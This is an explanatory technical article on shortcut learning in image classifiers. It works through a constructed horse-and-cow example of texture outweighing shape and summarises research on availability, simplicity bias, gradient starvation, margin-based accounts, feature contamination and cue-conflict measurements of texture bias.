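# Shortcut learning from nuisance variation: when image classifiers rely on texture and shape is the signal

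## Horses, cows and cats: signal, nuisance variation and shortcuts

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model answers correctly on its training data, and on new data of the same kind, by following a rule that fails when conditions change. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. In these classifiers, the rule is often based on texture, a repeated local pattern such as fur or skin that remains when someone cuts a picture into pieces and shuffles them.

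Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on photographs of horses, cows and cats in which the coat nearly gives the class away. The horses are sleek, the cows have rough patched hides and the cats are fluffy. The network does well on these photographs and on others from the same collection. Then someone shows it a sleek cat, and it outputs "horse". Shown a horse far off in a field, or one so wet that no coat pattern is legible, it does little better than guess. A person could still name each of these animals from its outline. (This is a constructed illustration; nobody ran the experiment.)

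The signal here is the animal's outline, the property of the input that should decide the label. Coat, lighting and background are nuisance variation, differences between pictures that should not affect the label. Shape can be local, meaning small outlines such as an ear or a hoof, or global, meaning the arrangement of the whole animal. A network can respond to hooves and ears without responding to how they fit together.

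### The example in numbers

Drop the cats and keep two classes in equal numbers, horse (y = +1) and cow (y = −1). Let c be the coat type, +1 for a coat typical of horses and −1 for one typical of cows. In the training pictures c matches y 95% of the time. Suppose also that the network has already boiled each picture down to two numbers, with independent bell-curve noise in each:

- texture reading = 4c + noise of standard deviation 1
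- shape reading = 0.5y + noise of standard deviation 0.1

A classifier that uses only the sign of the shape reading is wrong when the noise exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, in the wrong direction. This happens about once in 3.5 million pictures. A classifier that uses only the sign of the texture reading is right about 95% of the time. It misidentifies the coat in about three pictures in 100,000, so nearly all of its errors come from animals with the wrong coat.

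The texture rule's accuracy drops to 50% when the coat carries no information, either because horses and cows have each coat equally often or because the coat is too unclear to read and its measurement is pure noise. If every animal has the other species' coat, the rule is almost always wrong.

| Rule | Pictures like the training set | Coat carries no information | Every coat swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
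| Sign of the shape reading | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| Sign of the texture reading | 95% | 50% | under 0.01% |

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the training label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it. Shape is the more predictive feature here. Texture is more available because its reading ranges from about −4 to +4, while the shape reading ranges from −0.5 to +0.5. This eightfold difference in size is a large part of why models tend to learn texture first.

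The coat is also an example of structured noise, which is nuisance variation with a regular pattern that a model can learn and that averaging does not remove. Averaging the texture readings of a thousand horses removes nearly all the random noise, but the result is about 3.6, not zero. More pictures from the same source only make the coat pattern clearer.

Of the 10,000 training pictures, 4,750 show horses in horse coats, 4,750 show cows in cow coats, and the two mismatched combinations have 250 each. Each combination of label and nuisance is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The texture rule's worst-group accuracy is practically zero, but someone who looks only at its 95% average accuracy sees a decent classifier with a few unexplained errors.

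Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) generalize this kind of set-up in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. The joint probability of the label y, the nuisance z and the picture x is p(y) · p(z | y) · p(x | z, y), and only the middle factor, which links nuisance and label, may differ between data sources. In the horse and cow example, the 95% may change while the two formulas for the readings stay the same. Data from a source with a different link are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from conditions different from those that produced the training data. Other changes, such as a new camera, also count as OOD. Puli and colleagues prove for a small numerical family that the best possible predictor for one source can do worse on another than a predictor that ignores the picture. The last column of the table shows the same kind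 of result.

### How a network gets from picture to label

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of numbers that gives a large output wherever the pixels under it match its pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a dark spot. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and the network shrinks the grid of outputs along the way, so units deep in the network respond to larger regions of the picture.

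The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) starts differently, by cutting the picture into square patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The self-attention layers that follow update each patch's list with a weighted mix of information from all the patches, near or far.

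A convolutional network has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer. A transformer has very little of this and must learn from examples which patches lie next to each other, so it needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million pictures, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks.

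Both kinds of network compute a list of numbers from the input, called its representation. The last layer turns this list into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation. For each training picture, a loss function measures how badly the network's scores fit the label, and training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss. In the example, the network might compute a score f = a × texture + b × shape and answer "horse" when f is positive, with a loss of log(1 + exp(−y·f)). Training then means choosing a and b. Every picture counts equally in the average, so the 500 mismatched animals supply 5% of its terms. The network receives only pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes an animal a horse. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,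 and Confounders* (2024) puts this gap first among the reasons why models can learn shortcuts.

Engineers usually start with a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own smaller dataset.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

The 2024 survey builds its definition on the account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). That paper sorts decision rules into four levels, each narrower than the one before, and illustrates them with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

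1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some fit only those, as a network does that has memorised them.
3. Rules that also work on new pictures from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary held-out test set contains. Shortcuts belong here.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working when the distribution changes.

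In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore reached the third level: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The plain, non-convolutional network learned to use position. It scored well on held-out pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and class.

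A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. Accuracy on an ordinary test set does not distinguish it from the intended rule. The shortcut is slightly easier to detect in the horse and cow example than in the star and moon one, because the texture rule misclassifies 5% of even familiar pictures. But an engineer who does not know that 100% accuracy is attainable has no reason to suspect a problem at 95%.

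According to Geirhos and colleagues, four things jointly determine which rules are easy to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. They point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut in the star and moon task because of its architecture. But convolutional networks can still rely on texture. In their example, standard networks label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

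The weak point of the definition is the word "intended". Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and the 2024 survey makes the same point with birds. For someone who wants to sort them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction. Similarly, a vet grading the condition of animals' coats would call the coat the signal. Anyone judging a classifier therefore has to say first what it is for. One condition Geirhos and colleagues set for a good OOD test is a well-defined intended answer, and an image of a horse so distant that its outline is blurred along with its texture does not meet it.

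A spurious correlation is a link between a nuisance and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. It is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious, but for a classifier, stability usually matters more than causation. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Neither causes the other, but their correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction.

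How to fix a shortcut depends on where the correlation comes from. The 2024 survey separates world-induced correlations, such as waterbirds being found over water more often, from sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove only the sampling-induced kind, because a perfectly representative sample would still link waterbirds with water.

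"Nuisance" also has a stricter sense. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) reserves it for variables that affect the data but are statistically independent of the label. Coat is not a nuisance in this sense in the training pictures, because it predicts the label 95% of the time. The paper also proves that one can always describe the data by the label plus something independent of it. In the example, we can replace "which coat" with "is this the usual coat for the species". The answer is yes for 95% of horses and 95% of cows, so on its own it does not help predict the species. The stricter sense leaves out the variables that cause shortcuts, so the looser sense (whatever should not affect the label) is more practical for anyone repairing a classifier.

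The field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in use. The first is based on failure under changed conditions, the second on the lack of a causal link, and the third on fragility under tiny adversarial changes to the input. They propose their own measure, which compares pairs of pictures. For pairs with the same shape and different coats, it takes how often the model gives both pictures the same label and subtracts how often their true labels agree. It does the same for pairs with the same coat and different shapes. The shortcut bias is half the gap between the two results. Ignoring noise in the readings, the texture rule gets −1 for the first result and +1 for the second, so its bias is 1, the maximum. The shape rule's bias is 0. Forming the pairs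 requires knowing the coat and shape in every picture.

### Real cases

The best-known case is too poorly sourced to keep repeating. An army's neural network supposedly learned to spot tanks but was really detecting whether the weather was sunny or cloudy. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about the decade, the country, the photographs and the cue the network used, and none can be traced to a primary source. The story likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the 1960s, about whether the network might just be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that the network was doing this.

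In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which classified it as a jaguar. Several commercial services also failed, though some only after he rotated the picture by 90 degrees. He suggests that because leopards, jaguars and cheetahs have different spots, a network can tell them apart by counting matches to spot patterns, without learning the shape of the body, and that spotted sofas are too rare in the training data for training to discourage this. His explanation is plausible, but he offers it as a guess, and one sofa is not enough to establish it.

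*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides much better evidence, though for a cue that is not texture, because it tests the effect of both removing and adding the cue. The study examined a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that summarises a picture by statistics of small edge patterns, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Heatmaps of which pixels drove the model's decisions highlighted a source tag in the bottom left corner of some horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried one, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut out the tag, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

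A deep network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC data ignored the tag, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute partly to its pretraining on the larger and more varied ImageNet. The two models had almost the same average precision (a summary score out of 100) on horses, 80.5 for the Fisher vector model and 81.6 for the deep network, so the benchmark scores did not reveal this difference. The deep network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the uniform blue strips that padding had added at the picture's edge.

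The example of cows on beaches comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial tagging service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in a pasture, but "cow" was missing from its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea. This example is often cited but rests on only three photographs, so the measured result in the same paper deserves more weight. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and tested it on the same species in the same region. Its error was 19% at camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut these errors to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new sites. The scenery around the animal is therefore only part of the problem, and the rest could be lighting, viewpoint or background left inside the crop.

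These cases and the models involved are old. *Context is All You Need* (Delanois, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the beach cow error in VGG19, a convolutional network of the same era (2014), which labelled one such picture "French bulldog". When the researchers shifted the network's internal features away from beach scenes and towards farm scenes, it labelled the picture "ox". Shifting them towards city scenes did not help.

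The evidence on newer systems is broader but harder to interpret. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, on 124 everyday photographs with a misleading cue. The best model got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from random choice, while the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o had already got all the selected photographs wrong, which partly explains the low scores, and newer models have since replaced all 15. Most of the misleading cues were other objects in the scene rather than texture.

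Making models larger does not seem to be enough to stop them from relying on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that classify a picture by matching it to short text descriptions. Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. But the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05 on composite pictures of cars, where both the background and a nearby object could point to the wrong class.

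## Predicting which cue training will pick

### The first training step

Texture's advantage over shape appears after a single step of training. Suppose the score from the horse and cow example, f = a × texture + b × shape, is trained with the logistic regression loss log(1 + exp(−y·f)). If both weights start at zero, every picture has a score of 0, and one step of gradient descent with step size h changes each weight by h/2 times the average of y × the reading of its cue over the training pictures.

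- For texture this average is 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6, so a becomes 1.8h.
- For shape it is 0.5, so b becomes 0.25h.

A typical horse has a texture reading of 4 and a shape reading of 0.5. Texture adds 7.2h to its score and shape adds 0.125h, so texture contributes about 58 times as much. The eightfold difference between the readings affects both the weights and the readings they multiply. This alone would make the ratio 64, but the mismatched animals reduce it by a tenth.

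If we test the model at this point, a horse with a cow's coat scores about −7.1h, so the model calls it a cow. Because of noise in the readings, it still gets about four such horses in 100,000 right. If the coat carries no signal but the texture reading is still noisy, the model multiplies that noise by 1.8h, while shape adds only 0.125h. It then classifies a horse correctly only 53% of the time, although the shape reading is as clear as ever. With a texture reading of exactly zero, the same model would almost always be right, so the errors come from the large texture weight amplifying the noise.

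A linear model comes to rely mainly on shape if it is trained for long enough. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring noise in the readings, the texture weight levels off near 0.7 within a few dozen steps. The shape weight keeps growing slowly, and after about 1,000 steps the model classifies typical mismatched animals correctly. The best possible score for this example is 100 × the shape reading plus a texture term that stays between −2.9 and 2.9, so a typical horse gets 50 from its shape and at most 2.9 from its coat.

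Deep networks often still rely on shortcuts when their training loss is close to zero, even though the reasoning above implies that longer training should cure the problem. Researchers have proposed several further explanations.

### Availability and the hidden layer

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has two features, a shortcut and a core feature (the signal). A feature's value z follows a bell curve with mean μ·y and standard deviation 1, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Its predictivity, the chance that its sign matches the label, is ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)), where erf is the error function. The model receives only a list of 100 numbers, x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c. Each w is a fixed random direction, and each α scales that feature's contribution to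 the input. Raising α makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

The study measured shortcut bias, which is a trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. They relied too much on a shortcut with 64 times the amplification even when it was only 85% predictive, and the bias grew with the depth of the network. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create the bias.

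The theory behind this treats very wide two-layer networks, for which a fixed formula approximates the course of training. In a linear network the sensitivities to the two features always come out equal. With ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, the difference between the sensitivities has the sign of

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, so enough availability outweighs a lack of predictivity.

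In the horse and cow example, a·μ is the average reading for the class, 3.6 for texture and 0.5 for shape. The same averages set the first gradient step. The formula therefore predicts reliance on the coat, but only roughly, because the coat readings form two clumps instead of one bell curve. It also predicts the direction of the bias better than its size, because the proof approximates the ReLU formula and assumes little variation within each class.

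Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and used the areas of the two objects to set how available each cue was. At an availability ratio of four, the network over-relied on the circle even when its colour was the less predictive cue. They also used Waterbirds, a benchmark of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the bird. When they raised the background's predictivity and kept the bird's at 99%, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds.

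### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be more available because the rule for using it is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece when one class has low values and the other has high ones, two when one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, and more when the classes alternate more times.

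A theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units and d inputs, trained on data where two features each predict the label perfectly, one with a single cut and the other with two. After training, the weights on the one-cut feature are about 2/√k in size. The weights on the two-cut feature are at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d), close to their random starting values.

Their closest counterpart to the horses and cows pairs a one-cut feature that is 95% predictive with several seven-slab features that are each 100% predictive. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the experimenters shuffled the simple feature among the examples, accuracy dropped to 50%, so the networks were using only that feature. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%, so they could learn the complex ones. A search over learning rate, batch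 size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not help.

In one test, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time without a digit. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed inputs) fixed the problem.

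The results are clear because the features are artificial, but this also limits how far they apply to real images. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious cues are simple in their sense, and it is hard to count how many straight pieces a rule for recognising fur would need. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the reliance on semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

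### Gradient starvation

Simplicity helps explain which feature a network learns first, but the other feature could still catch up. Gradient starvation is one explanation for why it may not. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

In the horse and cow example, each picture's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + exp(y·f)), which is 0.5 at the start. Once the texture weight has levelled off, a horse with a horse's coat scores about 2.9, which reduces this factor to 0.05. The total update to the shape weight falls from 0.25 to under 0.05 per unit of step size, and half of what remains comes from the 500 mismatched animals. If every coat matched its species, the update would keep shrinking towards zero and the shape weight would never catch up with the texture weight.

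Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn this into a definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

They prove that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other when the two differ in strength and training couples them, again using an approximation for very wide networks. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. The objection matters to someone repairing a dataset, because predictivity and availability call for different changes.

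A small demonstration in the same paper uses points in a plane that form two interlocking curves. When the experimenters shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser did not change this.

One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)·f² on the score f. This discourages further increases in scores that are already high. In a test on handwritten digits, the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the digit shapes. These figures are optimistic because the experimenters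 used the test conditions to choose the settings.

### The margin argument and its critics

The linear model recovers in the horse and cow example partly because it has only two inputs. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a similar problem with 298 further inputs of pure noise. The shortcut is ±10 and its sign matches the label 90% of the time, while the stable feature is ±1 and always equals the label. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes through the data. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set but stayed below 40% on test data in which the shortcut disagreed with the label 90% of the time.

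Their explanation is based on the margin, y·f, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The log loss keeps falling as margins grow, so when some line separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the stable feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. Relying on the shortcut misclassifies about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those using the noise in each one. Weights built from that noise raise the margins of these examples in proportion to d, the number of inputs, and disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d.

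Let B be the size of the shortcut, and let w_z and w_y be the weights on the shortcut and the stable feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut counts for more than the stable feature (B·w_z > w_y) when fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, d is large relative to the number of exceptions, and B is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. The result also helps explain why the linear models of Hermann and colleagues were nearly unbiased. Their inputs contained two features and no extra noise, so the models had nothing they could use to memorise the exceptions. Photographs are full of incidental detail that a model could use this way, so long training is a poor remedy in practice.

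If large margins are the problem, training should aim for equal ones. In the linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with the same margin on every training example must rely on the stable feature alone. They tested four losses that penalise overly large margins, including spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% when group labels were used to choose settings, and from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7% without them. Each figure averages only two runs. The losses also helped on a dataset of online comments.

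Results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, suggest that such gains can be overstated. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the nuisance. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. In the later experiments, ordinary training reached 72.8% and spectral decoupling 81.4%. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points, so a poorly tuned baseline probably explains much of the gain first reported.

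The accounts also conflict on theory. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes early training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later, or how it chooses between two features that can each separate the classes with one straight boundary. They also note that spectral decoupling works in their linear task even though the task violates an assumption behind the original theory. Shah and colleagues found networks with needlessly small margins, which seems to contradict a preference for large ones, but the two groups measure different things in nonlinear networks. A classifier can have a large margin in its internal features even when a small change to the input flips its answer.

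In February 2026 a further analysis challenged the margin account itself. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, treat the training data as clusters, with large clusters for examples that follow the shortcut and small ones for the exceptions. For a linear network trained with squared error, and clusters whose average positions lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

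w = π·m / (V + π·m²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. If V is zero, the share cancels out and small clusters count as much as large ones. With m = 1 and shares of 47.5% and 2.5%, as for the matched and mismatched groups of horses, the large cluster gets 1.4 times the weight of the small one when V = 0.01 and ten times when V = 0.5.

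Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty on margins grows, the balance of features approaches the one squared error produces. Squared error already favours the large clusters, so controlling margins cannot fully prevent shortcut learning. The theorem about equal margins still holds, but it assumes a stable feature with no variation. Real animals vary in outline, so no rule based on shape gives every picture exactly the same margin. The formula also casts doubt on the assumption of small variance in the theory of Hermann and colleagues. However, the formula covers only linear networks and clusters at similar distances from the origin.

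Under all these accounts, a cue is likely to become a shortcut if it is large, simple or present in most of the training examples. The accounts differ on how to fix the problem, and the 2026 result suggests that changing the loss will often need to be combined with changing the data.

### Tests of size, noise and complexity

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether convolutional networks favour texture as such. They paired ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four colours) to give 45 possible classes, then split these into nine datasets of five classes so that each feature appeared once per dataset. After training ResNet-18 on each dataset, they showed it images that paired features from different classes and recorded which feature decided its answer.

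The features that covered more pixels won more often. When the experimenters made the large features small and the small ones large, the ranking reversed. With size under control they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. Reliance on a feature fell when its colour varied more between pictures, when it resembled a feature of another class, or when it was missing from some pictures of its class. They summarise this as

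preference = signal (pixel count) − noise (deviation + overlap + lack of predictivity)

The formula has no fitted coefficients, so it can predict which way a change will push the network's choice of cue, but not which cue the network will learn when two are closely matched. A separate test shows why the noise term matters. The experimenters added a single pixel to handwritten digits, at a position that depended on the class. The network learned the pixel and could not classify digits without it, although the digit covers far more of the picture. The pixel is the same in every image of a class, whereas the handwriting varies. When the experimenters restricted the training set to digits very close to the average of their class, the network learned the digits instead.

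Wolff and Wolff also reconsidered the best-known evidence for texture reliance, which comes from cue-conflict images. These have the shape of one class and the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 21.4% on the original images, where the texture also covers the background. Masking the background raised this to 66.3%. Halving the size of the masked object raised it further to 87.7%, though its answers then matched either cue in only 57% of the images.

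The network had not changed, so a low shape bias partly reflects how much texture the test image contains. Still, fur takes up more of a real animal's image than its outline does. Random cropping in training can favor texture further, because a crop often keeps the fur and loses the outline.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined the label perfectly, so no cue was more predictive than another. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. A plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all followed colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. When any other cue defined it, the plain network and the transformer scored at the chance level of 33.3%. On photographs of faces, all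 three networks relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and then age.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured the smallest network that could learn each cue with a training error below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not learn orientation to that accuracy. They connect this to a theoretical bound: the chance that random weights produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Simple rules therefore take up much more of the space of weights that training searches.

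The strong reliance on colour and the finding that colour, shape and texture are equivalent come from different designs, so they may not conflict. Wolff and Wolff gave each feature its own patch of the picture and matched the patches for size. Scimeca and colleagues used pictures in which a single object carried all the cues, so colour filled every pixel of the object while shape showed only at its edge. Their design is closer to an animal and its coat, although none of the cues was a texture.

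### How reliable the cue is, and when

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often a texture matched the label. They call this match rate p the cue's precision. With K classes, the texture carries

I = log₂K + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

bits of information about the label. For ten classes that is 0 bits at p = 0.1, 1.7 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.3 bits at p = 1.

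In the June 2026 study's main test on photographs, the experimenters laid a texture over small pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. They then fitted a simple classifier to fixed representations, mostly from pretrained networks. The table gives averages over seven representations. For the last row, they degraded the training pictures but kept the texture perfectly predictive.

| Texture matches label in training | Accuracy, same match rate as training | Accuracy, texture of another class | Answers that follow the conflicting texture |
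|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded pictures | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

Most of the damage occurs as the match between texture and label rises from 75% to 100%, so a modest number of exceptions helps a lot. Degrading the images is no substitute for these exceptions, since a blurry image can still contain a texture that predicts the label.

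The evidence that early training has a special role is weaker. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from scratch, first with textures that matched the class at various rates and then with a texture that nearly always matched it. Before the second stage, networks trained at a 10% match rate followed the conflicting texture in 6.8% of cases, compared with 74.7% for those trained at 75%. One pass through the second dataset raised the 6.8% to 82.7%, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture every time. Early training protected against texture reliance for longer in simpler tasks with drawn shapes or digits. For anyone fine-tuning on photographs, the final dataset deserves at least as much attention as the pretraining dataset.

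### Feature contamination

Even a nuisance with no link to the label can cause failures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, showed that networks can learn such features along with the useful ones. Suppose that grass appears equally often behind horses and cows. During training a ReLU unit tends to become active for one class only, for example horses. An update changes the unit's weights only for pictures that activate it, so the push towards a background feature with value z is proportional to the average of

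(+1 for a horse, −1 for a cow) × (1 if the unit is active, otherwise 0) × z

The horse pictures add grass to the unit's weights. The cow pictures would subtract the same amount, but they rarely activate the unit. In a linear network, every picture changes the weights, so the two contributions cancel and the background weights stay near zero.

The unit ends up responding to horse shape plus grass. This does no harm while every picture contains grass. On a new background, the grass part can turn negative and pull the unit's total below zero, so the unit outputs zero even though the horse is in full view. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks, error approaches zero on familiar data but stays substantial on the shifted data. The test backgrounds in their theorem take values that never occurred in training, so the result concerns new kinds of nuisance, such as a coat colour missing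 from the training set, and not a reshuffling of familiar ones.

They suspect that the same mechanism operates in deep networks. In one experiment, they trained new networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP and other large pretrained models, which are robust to changed conditions. The new networks matched the originals on familiar data, but on test sets related to ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Reproducing a good representation on the training images evidently does not guarantee a good one on other images. The link to contamination is less certain, because the supporting heatmaps and measurements of unit activity fit the theory but do not exclude other causes.

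Contamination limits how much balancing a dataset can help. Including equal numbers of images with each coat in every class removes the spurious correlation between coat and class, but the network may still fail on a coat it has never seen.

### What to check before training

- Count the pictures for each combination of label and suspected nuisance. A nuisance that matches the label more than about 90% of the time, with few exceptions, is a warning sign.
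- Compare how much of the picture each cue covers and how much it varies within a class. A large, uniform coat is a stronger competitor than a small outline seen from many angles. A tiny mark that never varies can also win.
- Find out how small a network can be and still learn each cue on its own. Murali, Puli and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, found that a spurious feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier than the core feature. A short trial run can reveal this, because the early layers pick up easy features first.
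- If labels for the suspected cue exist, measure its availability with the score of Lim and colleagues, gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖). The list g contains the labels that the cue alone would give, and the table K records how strongly training on one picture changes the output for another. On Waterbirds and CelebA, 500 pictures were enough to show a higher score for the shortcut labels than for the true ones.
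- List the nuisances that hardly vary in the training set but will vary in use, even if they have no link to the label.
- Repeat these checks on the fine-tuning data, since a short final stage with a reliable shortcut can undo earlier care.

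## Measuring reliance on texture with conflicting cues

An engineer can find out which cue a trained network follows by showing it pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The standard test of this kind dates from 2018, when researchers still disagreed about whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape.

### The evidence for shape and for texture

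In the usual account, a network's early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this the shape hypothesis. It had some support. Visualisations of units deep in a network often highlighted object parts. Kubilius and colleagues found in 2016 that networks could name about 40% of objects from black silhouettes, and Ritter and colleagues found in 2017 that networks, like children, rely on shape more than colour.

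Other results suggested that image classifiers rely on texture. In 2015 Gatys and colleagues reduced a network's internal outputs to Gram matrices. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places, summed over the whole image, so it shows which local patterns occur together but not where they are. A linear classifier given only these matrices did almost as well on ImageNet as the full network.

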